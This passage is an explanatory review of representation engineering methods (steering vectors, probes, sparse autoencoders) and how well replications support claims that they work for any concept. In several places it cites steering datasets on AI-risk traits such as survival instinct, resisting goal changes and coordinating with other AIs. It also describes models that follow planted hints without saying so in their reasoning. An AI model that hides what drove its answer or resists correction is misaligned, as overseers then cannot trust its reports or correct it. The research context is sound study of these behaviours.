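# Do Representation Engineering Methods Work for Any Concept? What Replications Found

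## What do these methods do, and what would make one general?

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for reading and changing a language model's behaviour through the numbers it computes internally. The term comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which divided the area into reading (finding how a model represents something such as honesty) and control (altering that representation to change the output). The paper applied a small set of techniques to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, fairness, memorised text and several other subjects. One of its tools was a template for asking a model to consider the amount of some concept in a passage, with a blank for the concept's name.

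A user can write anything in the template's blank. Many later papers similarly present methods for detecting or steering whatever concept the user names. That covers a lot, because the field uses the word "concept" loosely. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, counts any human-understandable feature as a concept, including behaviours, tasks, entities, pieces of knowledge and personality traits. By this definition, baseball, flattery and the habit of answering in French are all concepts.

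### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In current models, an activation often has more than 1,000 entries (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

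The layers do not overwrite each other's work. Each one reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update for one layer in two steps, which combine into:

x(next layer) = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Each block's output is added to a running sum that researchers call the residual stream, a view that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the activation equals the token's starting list of numbers plus everything the layers have added.

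This makes the methods possible. An engineer can add her own list of numbers to the sum at layer 15, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. Researchers talk about directions because a list of 1,000 numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Many papers assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in that space, and that distance along it gives the concept's strength. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is supported by a good deal of evidence but has some known exceptions. For example, Wehner and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle.

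### Three ways to find baseball

Suppose the engineer wants a model to talk about baseball. She collects sentences that mention it and sentences that do not, preferably in pairs that differ in little else: "the crowd cheered when she stole second base" beside "the crowd cheered when she walked on stage". She runs them all through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts. The result is the difference in means, v, and she uses it as a steering vector:

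h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation on some new text, h' is the activation that the model continues with, and α sets the strength. In a toy model whose activations have three entries, if the baseball sentences average (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the others average (0.5, 0.5, 1.5), then v is (1.5, 0, −0.5). With α = 2, a neutral activation of (0.4, 1.0, 1.2) becomes (3.4, 1.0, 0.2). A negative α pushes the activation away from baseball.

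*DISCO* (2025) reports that steering vectors are the most common technique in the field, and that the difference in means has generally worked better than other ways of building them. An influential version, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), averages over hundreds of contrasting pairs to reduce noise and adds the vector at every token after the prompt. One weakness is that the added vector αv is the same whatever h is, so a text already full of baseball is pushed as far as a recipe for soup. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation because the behaviour after steering then depends on the starting value of h as well as on α.

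A probe uses the same two piles of sentences to detect baseball. It is a small classifier, and in its linear form it computes

p = σ(w·h)

where w is a list of weights, w·h multiplies matching entries of w and h and adds up the products, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until p comes out high on the baseball sentences and low on the rest. (Most versions also add a constant inside the brackets.) With w = (2, 0, −1), the average baseball activation above gives σ(3), or about 0.95, and the average of the others gives σ(−0.5), or about 0.38. The engineer then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and flags whatever scores above it.

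With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) she starts from the other end. She labels nothing and collects activations from a very large body of ordinary text. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. Each entry of f measures how strongly one feature is present, and the decoder contains a direction for each feature. Zhang and colleagues put the usual size of this dictionary of features at 16 to 128 times the length of the activation, so for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the dictionary would have about 65,000 to 524,000 features.

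Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in f, so it penalises using many features at once. (Some versions, such as the one in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), count the non-zero entries instead.) λ sets the trade-off between the two. Suppose a sentence about a catcher's hand signals can be rebuilt from "baseball" alone, at strength 3 with an error of 0.5, or from "baseball" at 2.5 plus "secret codes" at 1.5, with an error of 0.3. At λ = 0.1 the pair has the lower total, 0.7 against 0.8. At λ = 0.5 the single feature does, 2.0 against 2.3. So which features the method finds depends partly on the λ the researcher chose.

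In the last step, a person or a language model reads the passages on which each feature fires most strongly and writes a label for it. If a feature is labelled "baseball", an engineer can use it as a detector, or steer the model by holding the feature's value high or by adding its decoder direction to h. But the engineer may find only a feature for a related concept. For example, *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) shows a feature labelled "Preparation and Strategy in Sports", which fires on words such as "when" and "turn" in text about a batter waiting to go in. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes the idea that each feature stands for a single concept as a hypothesis.

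The families of methods therefore fail in different ways on a new concept. Difference in means always returns a vector, even for two random sets of sentences, and training a probe always returns weights. Neither result shows that the method works for the concept, which only a test on fresh examples can do. With an SAE, the failure can be obvious because no feature matches the concept, but a feature with a plausible name may hide this.

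### Five kinds of generality

"It works for any concept" runs together several claims that need different tests.

| Generality across | The question, for a method first shown on baseball |
|---|---|
| Concepts | Does the same recipe work for chess, sarcasm and tax law? |
| Inputs | Does it work on nearly every passage of the kind tested, or only on average? |
| Kinds of data | Does a detector fitted on newspaper reports work on radio transcripts, or in Spanish? |
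| Models | Does it work on a larger model, or on another developer's? |
| Tasks | Does a direction that detects baseball also steer towards it? Does a vector that shifts multiple-choice answers also shift a long essay? |

A method can easily have one of these and lack another. For example, a baseball probe might catch 98% of baseball stories in newspapers it has never seen, with few false alarms, but only half of baseball radio commentary, where the speaker says "two on, one out, here's the pitch" and never names the sport. This probe generalises well across inputs but not across kinds of data, and testing it only on newspapers would not show the failure. A method can also work for one task and fail at another. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that correctly detect a concept in a model's activations but suppress the concept when added to them.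 Zou and colleagues had warned in 2023 that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it.

Wehner and colleagues conclude that representation engineering methods tend to control models more effectively than prompting or fine-tuning (further training on examples), which gives their criticisms more weight. They describe survivorship bias in the concepts reported. Papers that propose a method rarely show a concept on which it fails, while neutral investigations often find some. Reporting concept coverage, the share of a stated and sampled list of concepts on which a method succeeds, would expose this difference. They also object that many papers give only the average effect across inputs. If a vector raises a baseball score by 2 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30, the average gain is 1.1 points, which hides that the method backfires on almost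 a third of prompts.

Their remaining complaints follow the same pattern. Most papers test on data much like the data they used to build the vector, which the survey says makes results overly optimistic. Most experiments use models of 3 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so they provide little evidence about the largest systems. There is much more evidence that steering controls short answers than that it controls long texts and conversations, and only 35% of papers report how the intervention affected the model's other abilities. Small changes of setting can also make a working method fail. A published success therefore usually covers one or two rows of the table, and a reader should not assume the others, though none of this proves any particular claim false.

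### What counts as a replication

Follow-up studies do three quite different jobs under the one name of replication.

Some replications rerun the original code on the original data and model. This can catch bugs, lucky random seeds and settings missing from the paper, but it cannot show that a method is general, because it tests only the cases chosen for the original paper.

Other replications repeat the test on new data or new models to see whether the method generalizes. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), for example, took an existing method for making a model refuse requests and applied it to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trying every layer of each. When such a test fails, the original result may still be correct for the original data and models.

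The third job is to add a baseline the original left out. Suppose the baseball probe is right 96% of the time, and a search for "inning", "pitcher" and a few dozen other words is right 97% of the time. The probe's figure would still be correct, but the word search would show that one doesn't need the model's activations to find baseball. The results of such comparisons depend a good deal on who runs them, and Wehner and colleagues caution that most of the comparisons in their survey come from papers proposing representation engineering methods, which biases the tally in the field's favour.

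Even a successful replication may confirm less than it seems to. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) retested on open models a published account of how a language model plans its rhymes, including features at the line break for the planned word. It recovered the shape of the original's curve but could not find the features, and the paper notes that matching the curve does not mean finding the same circuit. The original gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replication had to guess at parameters. Its measure of success also counted lines that merely repeated the injected word, and the effect changed sign once the study controlled for this.

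Outsiders sometimes cannot rerun an experiment. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several prominent results on learned dictionaries come from companies' reports on their own closed models. Without access to those models, other researchers can only try the published methods on different ones. If a method fails there, they cannot tell whether the original result was mistaken or holds only for the original model.

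A replication is independent when no author of the original takes part. In a second paper from the same group, even an excellent one, the same people choose the prompts and decide what counts as success. Independent replications can still be biased or flawed. A rival team may have its own method to promote, and a study that reuses the original's dataset repeats any flaws in it.

### Counting the errors of a detector

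Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 passages about baseball and 45 of 900 passages about other topics. Its false negative rate, the share of baseball passages it misses, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of other passages it wrongly flags, is 5%. But 45 of the 125 flagged passages, more than a third, are not about baseball. When a concept is rare, a low false positive rate still produces many false alarms.

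Both rates change with the threshold, so papers often report AUROC, which does not depend on one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen baseball passage scores higher than a randomly chosen passage about something else. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so it stays the same if every score drops by the same amount on a new kind of text, but a detector that keeps its old threshold may then miss most of what it used to catch.

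False negatives are also easier to overlook than false positives, especially with SAE features. Someone who reads the passages on which a "baseball" feature fires will notice any that are about cricket, but won't see the baseball passages on which it did not fire. To count those, a researcher needs passages that someone chose and labelled without looking at the feature.

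## Do steering vectors work across behaviours, inputs, models and tasks?

Three papers from 2023 did much to popularise steering vectors. Together they covered some conversation topics, sentiment, toxicity, truthfulness and seven traits of AI assistants. Later researchers applied the same or similar methods to dozens of behaviours, looked at individual inputs as well as averages, and in one case tested 36 models. Steering usually worked on average, but it had little or no effect on some behaviours and backfired on a large minority of inputs.

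### What the founding papers showed

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built each vector from a single pair of prompts. For example, they subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and added the difference while the model completed "I hate you because". The model wrote a declaration of love instead of an insult. A wedding vector, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL (a small model from 2019), raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. On film reviews, steering raised the share of negative openings that Llama 3 8B continued positively from 42% to 67%. But the same model's toxicity score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, and steering did not clearly increase mentions of art, one of the everyday topics they tried.

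The researchers said they had iterated over prompt pairs to get these examples to work, and they put some failed vectors in an appendix. The examples therefore show that good vectors exist for some concepts, but not how likely a new concept is to have one.

Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues published the same year, dealt only with truthfulness. According to Turner and colleagues, it uses probes to find attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) whose activations differ between true and false statements, then shifts those activations in the direction associated with true statements.

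*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* was a broader study, covering seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (here, accepting changes to one's goals), hallucination, short-sighted choices between rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. For each contrasting pair, the researchers took one question with two possible answers, appended "A" to one copy and "B" to the other, and recorded the activations at that letter. They then tested each vector on 50 new questions, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2.

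They concluded that the method could consistently steer all seven behaviours, but their tables are a little more mixed. In the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. In written answers from the 7B model, which GPT-4 scored, the refusal vector had almost no effect in either direction, and subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs raised the score for that behaviour from 0.26 to 0.58. Most of the other results moved in the intended direction, but seven behaviours are too few to show whether such exceptions are rare.

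### Steerability on forty datasets

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an independent replication on 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They kept the original work's datasets on AI risk, sycophancy and truthfulness. They took the rest from a large collection of questions about an assistant's personality and opinions, drawing three datasets at random per category, which prevented them from selecting only behaviours that steer well. A typical question gives the model a statement, such as one about pursuing its goals in secret, and asks whether it would say this. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, as in the original, and added Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

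Their measure works as follows. Before a model converts its output into probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit. For each question they computed

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

at seven steering strengths λ between −1.5 and 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to m against λ and took its slope as the steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope reduces to

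s = Σ λm / Σ λ²

A steerability of 2 means that each extra unit of steering strength raises the logit difference by about 2. If steerability is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour, and the input is called anti-steerable.

Steerability varied widely between and within behaviours. On a dataset about accepting a neutral change of goals, most questions clustered around a high value. On one about short-sighted rewards, the questions formed two clusters. For some datasets, one of the clusters lay below zero, and in several of these almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Tan and colleagues call many behaviours unsteerable because their median steerability was so low.

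An average can hide this. Suppose a dataset has ten questions, the desired answer is labelled B in five and A in the other five, and questions within each group behave alike. The entries are values of m.

| | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = +1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired answer is B | −3.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Desired answer is A | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Average of all ten | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

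The vector backfires on half of the questions, even though the average rises in a straight line and a graph of it would look like ideal steering. These numbers would result if the vector added 0.8 to the desired answer and 1.6 to whichever answer is labelled B. The two effects add up to 2.4 when the desired answer is B, and otherwise the result is 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8.

Tan and colleagues found this kind of dependence on labels in their real data, although they had randomised the labels to prevent it. About half of the pairs behind each vector subtracted an A from a B, and the other half did the reverse, so that the letters would cancel out. Many datasets were still easier to steer towards one letter, which was B for the dataset on neutral goal changes and A for one on whether the model knows that it is a language model. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", models were generally easier to steer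 towards "Yes". These two biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Standard corrections for a model's bias towards a letter would not help, because they shift m by the same amount at every steering strength and so don't change the slope.

### Does a better prompt fix it?

The wording of the training examples is an obvious possible cause of unreliable steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. Their prompts combined one or more of three elements, giving seven kinds of prompt: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For each kind, they built one vector per dataset from 250 examples and tested it on 500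 others.

All seven kinds of prompt worked on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. Steering moved 29% to 43% of test inputs in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of prompt. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. On the six least steerable datasets, the average effect was negative for some kinds of prompt.

Vectors for the same behaviour were often quite different, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). So nearly unrelated directions can have similar effects on the same questions and fail on similar datasets.

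The study is independent of Tan and colleagues, but it reused their measure, one of their models and most of their material, so it confirms their result more than it extends it. An input counts as anti-steerable if m falls at all, so a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 counts as much as a drop from 1 to −1, which would flip the answer. The 29% to 43% of inputs counted as anti-steerable can therefore include some whose answers steering didn't change.

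### Changed prompts and new tasks

Steering vectors often still work when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues built vectors with an ordinary prompt, then applied them after telling the model to adopt or reject the trait, for example with the line "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They also tested cases where the user's instruction contradicted the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the conversation. They ranked the datasets by steerability before and after the change. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen, but behaviours that had been easy to steer mostly remained so.

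Steering vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts, although this link was weak. Tan and colleagues point out that this is inconvenient, because people mainly want steering for things the model does not normally do.

All of these tests used multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that steering looks best in constrained settings like this. Two studies from July 2026 looked at longer text and reached rather different conclusions about transfer.

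Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They added a hint towards a wrong answer to each question, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor or a tip from an unethical insider. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them. The steering vector was meant to make the model mention the hint.

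In Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models tested, the vector for the professor's hint raised the share of responses that acknowledged the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), 10 points on BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and 6 points on GPQA (graduate-level science). On MMLU, the model chose the hinted answer about as often as before, but the share of those choices in which it did not acknowledge the hint fell from 31% to 5%.

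These vectors worked about as well on a different kind of hint as on the kind they were built for, and the same held across the three question sets. When a vector was applied to a different question set, the size of its effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of that set's own vector, but at only 0.22 with its effect on the set it came from. The first figure is somewhat too high because both quantities share the same test items, but the pattern held when the researchers split the items in half to check. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from MMLU and BBH had no effect on those two sets but still helped on GPQA. A vector that fails on the question set it was built from may therefore still work on another.

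The averages again combine gains and losses. With the professor's hint on GPQA, 22% of Gemma 3 12B's responses began to mention the hint and 16% stopped, for a net gain of 6 points. Earlier in 2026, Occhipinti and colleagues had reported that steering led up to 46% of responses to mention the hint, but they counted only responses that had not mentioned it before steering, and listed the losses separately. Nguyen and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly.

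Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found that steering vectors transferred much less reliably for writing style. They built vectors for 36 preferences, from bullet points to rhyme, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector, they searched for the strength that showed the style most clearly while keeping the text coherent. Even with this tuning, some vectors barely changed the style and others made the text incoherent.

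The styles that worked in both models were mostly ones that language models often produce without steering, or that affect a whole text evenly: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions, and words in capitals. Rhyme, screenplays, tweets, conditional sentences and third-person narration were among the worst. The method applies a constant push throughout the text, which Subbiah and colleagues suggest suits a formal tone better than rhyme, because rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

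They then moved from short questions to emails and summaries. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style, which had been among the worst, improved a lot. However, GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the emails and summaries from −2 to 2. Some of the apparent loss, and perhaps some of the tweet style's gain, may come from differences in how the two judges score.

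They also tried several styles at once. With two vectors, the average score for style fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with one vector, depending on the model and on how they combined the vectors. With four, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2. One of the methods gives every vector the same length and takes the mean:

h' = h + α · (1/n) Σ v/‖v‖

Here n is the number of vectors and ‖v‖ is the length of v. If the vectors are at right angles to each other, each style receives a push of α/n. With the team's value of α = 8 for one layer of Llama, this is 4 for each of two styles and 2 for each of four. Some of the decline in this method therefore comes from the weaker push on each style. The text also became more coherent as the team added styles, as expected from a weaker push, and the researchers think α probably needs to rise with n. The other methods had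 the opposite problem and produced incoherent text.

### Other models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test across models. It retested three methods related to steering vectors, but not contrastive activation addition, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the three, DoLa, adds no vector. It tries to make answers more factual by comparing the model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier one. Its inventors reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. On one measure from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, they reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 for the 7B model. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original calculation left out a normalising step. With the step included, they got 0.52, which is still a real gain. But of nine other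 models, only Pythia 6.9B improved much, and the score of Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to replace worked examples in the prompt. Ordinarily, a model shown a few pairs such as "France, Paris" will give the capital of the next country. To make a function vector, researchers record the outputs of selected attention heads while the model processes such examples, average each head's outputs, and sum the averages. They then add this vector to the activations on a prompt that has no examples. The cruder task vector method overwrites the activation at one layer with one recorded from a prompt with examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation, and compared the results with each model's accuracy when given five worked examples.

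| Method | Reaches half of five-example accuracy | Reaches 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The percentages are shares of all model-task combinations. They are favourable to steering because they use the best layer for each combination, and the second row also uses the best strength and number of heads.

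The search more than doubled the share of combinations that reach 90%, which means many failures came from settings that suited the original model but not others. The inventors of function vectors had found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. Mistral 7B needed 128 before the vector for capitals had any effect, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. But for 24% of combinations, no setting in the search reached even half of the yardstick. The team found no clear explanation in the models' architecture. Training a model to follow instructions helped function vectors and hurt task vectors.

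This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' conclusion that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset and not of the model. Their rankings of datasets for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B had a correlation of 0.77, and further checks on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B also gave high correlations. These correlations show that the same behaviours tend to be easier to steer in different models, but they don't show that the effect is equally strong in each. The methods also differ, and function vectors depend on particular attention heads, which probably makes them more sensitive to how a model is built.

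Larger models may be easier to steer. In the study of hints, Nguyen and colleagues saw almost no average effect in the 4B and 9B models. However, they chose the layer for each vector with a probe that had overfitted its training data, so poor layer choices could explain some of the null results. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) counted steerable concepts in five Pythia models, which share one design. The number rose from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 of 23 in the largest, with no gain between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the evidence on frontier models comes from the companies that own them. Billa cites an Anthropic report in which researchers found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with effects on its behaviour.

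### Is it the concept, the model or the recipe?

Steering can fail because the engineer chose the wrong layer, strength or examples, which is easy to fix. It can also fail because the model has no single direction for the concept or because the model differs from others, and neither of these is easy to fix.

Billa makes the best case that failures come from how steering is done, particularly the choice of layer. Engineers often steer at the middle of the network. Billa tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris in two small models. At the middle layer, the vector had no effect on either model. At a later layer, it made Gemma 2 2B place Big Ben in the heart of Paris.

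To find the right layer in advance, Billa uses the logit lens. This tool applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer and reads off which token would win if the model stopped there. Billa's measure is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct answer. The reasoning is that the output step is roughly linear. Writing C for that step and d for the steering vector,

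C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so steering raises the probability of "Paris" only if C(d) itself favours "Paris". At early layers it usually doesn't, even when the information is there. A trained probe classified the concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early ones changed nothing. This is another case in which a direction that is good for detection is useless for control.

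The same measure also identifies concepts for which steering doesn't work at any layer. For "which continent is this in?", its highest value across layers was about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts about odd and even numbers, the measure mostly stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Across 24 concepts, the rank correlation between the measure and the steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

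These correlations are high, but they somewhat overstate how well the measure predicts steering. In a first set of five concepts with uneven formats, the correlation was only 0.18. The strong result appeared after Billa built matched sets of questions with two possible answers each. Easy cases also account for some of the correlation, since a concept that scores zero will hardly steer. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the others. The measure can also select a bad layer. For geography, it selected layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, where steering had 0.1% of its effect at layer 22. All of the main tests used single-token answers, so they provide little evidence about rhyme or sycophancy.

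The failures in the forty datasets seem to come from the concepts themselves, or at least from how the datasets present them, since the layer, the model and the examples have largely been ruled out. Tan and colleagues suspected a poor choice of layer, so they searched all layers again for the behaviours that had steered worst. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. These behaviours also tended to fail in both models, and Braun and colleagues could not get them to steer well with other prompts.

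Braun and colleagues found signs of this in the activations. A steering vector is the average of activation differences, one for each training question, and these can point in different directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with that average. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) give the same steering vector, but each has a similarity of only 0.45 with it, so the vector represents the individual questions poorly. Across the 36 datasets, higher similarity went with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

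A second predictor was how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. The researchers projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and computed

d' = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two groups along this line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages lie at 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d' is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d' is 1 and they overlap heavily. Datasets with a high d' were easier to steer. An engineer can compute both numbers from the training examples before steering anything, though so far they have support from only one model and one format of question.

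The causes of the other failures are harder to identify. Subbiah and colleagues tried only layers 16 and 20, so a style that failed there might work at another layer. Emoji steered well in Qwen but not in Llama, while onomatopoeia steered well in Llama but not in Qwen, which suggests that the model or the tuning mattered more than the concept. The weak results for hints in small models could come from the models or from the choice of layer. The way the vector was built is a less likely cause, since Nguyen and colleagues tried four methods and got much the same effects.

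The failures in the forty datasets may not be due to the concepts themselves. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets might be too small or of poor quality, that the model might not represent the behaviour along a line, or that what people regard as one behaviour might be several in the model. "Short-sighted about rewards", for instance, could cover both impatience and bad arithmetic. If so, an engineer who splits the examples into two groups might get two good vectors instead of one bad one. Telling these explanations apart would require at least two independently written datasets for the same behaviour, but nearly all of this evidence rests on one dataset per behaviour.

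## Does "universal" steering hold for any concept one names?

The broadest claim of generality in this literature comes from *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin, published in *Science* in February 2026. The team tried to steer towards 512 concepts, whereas Tan and colleagues used forty datasets. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the method can find and manipulate "any general concept" in a language model. According to UC San Diego's slightly more cautious *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the researchers could not test closed models such as Claude but expect the method to work on any open model.

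The best evidence on how many of the 512 concepts the method steers comes from a follow-up. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reran the original recipe on Llama 3.1 8B and got a 49% success rate, compared with 95% using a different recipe.

### How the method finds a direction

Like a probe, the method learns from labelled examples, but its classifier is nonlinear. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the *Science* paper, describes it in full. The classifier, a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), repeats two steps at each layer of the model.

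The first step is kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new activation z from its similarity to the training activations xᵢ:

f(z) = Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ), where K(z, x) = exp(−√((z − x)ᵀ M (z − x)) / L)

The algorithm solves for weights αᵢ that make the predictions match the labels, which are 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. L controls how fast similarity decreases with distance. M is a square matrix that sets how much each direction counts towards distance. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.

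The second step works out which directions matter to the predictions. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) lists how much the prediction would change if one nudged each entry of xᵢ. The algorithm multiplies each gradient by itself to form a matrix and averages over the n training examples:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

This is the average gradient outer product. Suppose activations have only two entries and there are two training examples, with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their outer products are [[4, 2], [2, 1]] and [[4, −2], [−2, 1]], which average to [[4, 0], [0, 1]]. In the next round, a gap of 1 in the first entry counts as a distance of 2, while a gap of 1 in the second still counts as 1. The classifier is then refit with the new distances, and the process repeats for several rounds.

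Finally, the method takes the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive. In the example, this is (1, 0). The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the one that gives a positive correlation with the labels.

To detect a concept, the method then measures the activation along one or more of these directions at every layer and trains a final classifier on the combined measurements. To steer, it multiplies each layer's direction by a strength ε, which is the same for all layers, and adds the result to that layer's activations at every token. The steering is therefore linear, like ordinary difference-in-means steering, and only the search for the direction is nonlinear. UC San Diego reports that finding and steering towards a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples.

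### What the 512 concepts are

The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears (marriage, insects, buttons), experts (medievalist, social influencer), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), places that someone loves (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson). These examples come from MIT News.

The researchers build the training set for a fear of marriage from 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. For half of the statements, they first tell the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The method then learns to distinguish the model's activations on the two halves.

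The benchmark tests each steered model with five questions, using a different set for each class of concept. A model steered towards a fear, for example, might be asked to name the scariest thing in the world in 20 words or fewer. The model answers each question at several steering strengths, and GPT-4o marks each answer 1 if it shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The concept's score is the average of the highest mark for each question, so it is always a multiple of 20%.

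The list of 512 concepts is long but rather narrow. Every concept is a role or mood that the model can already adopt when prompted. None resembles the rhymes and third-person narration that Subbiah and colleagues struggled to steer, or Billa's odd and even numbers. Success on all 512 would show that the method works for almost anything one puts into the five templates, not that it works for every concept.

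### From half to nearly all

Davarmanesh and colleagues changed two details of the method. The first was the token at which they recorded activations. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The original method always used the closing marker. For each layer, the follow-up instead used the token that drew most on the instruction about the concept in the attention block.

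The second change was to the labels. An instruction to act as someone afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but the original labelled both 1. The follow-up used the amount of attention to the instruction as a graded label. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Class | Original recipe | Token chosen by attention | Graded labels as well |
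|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
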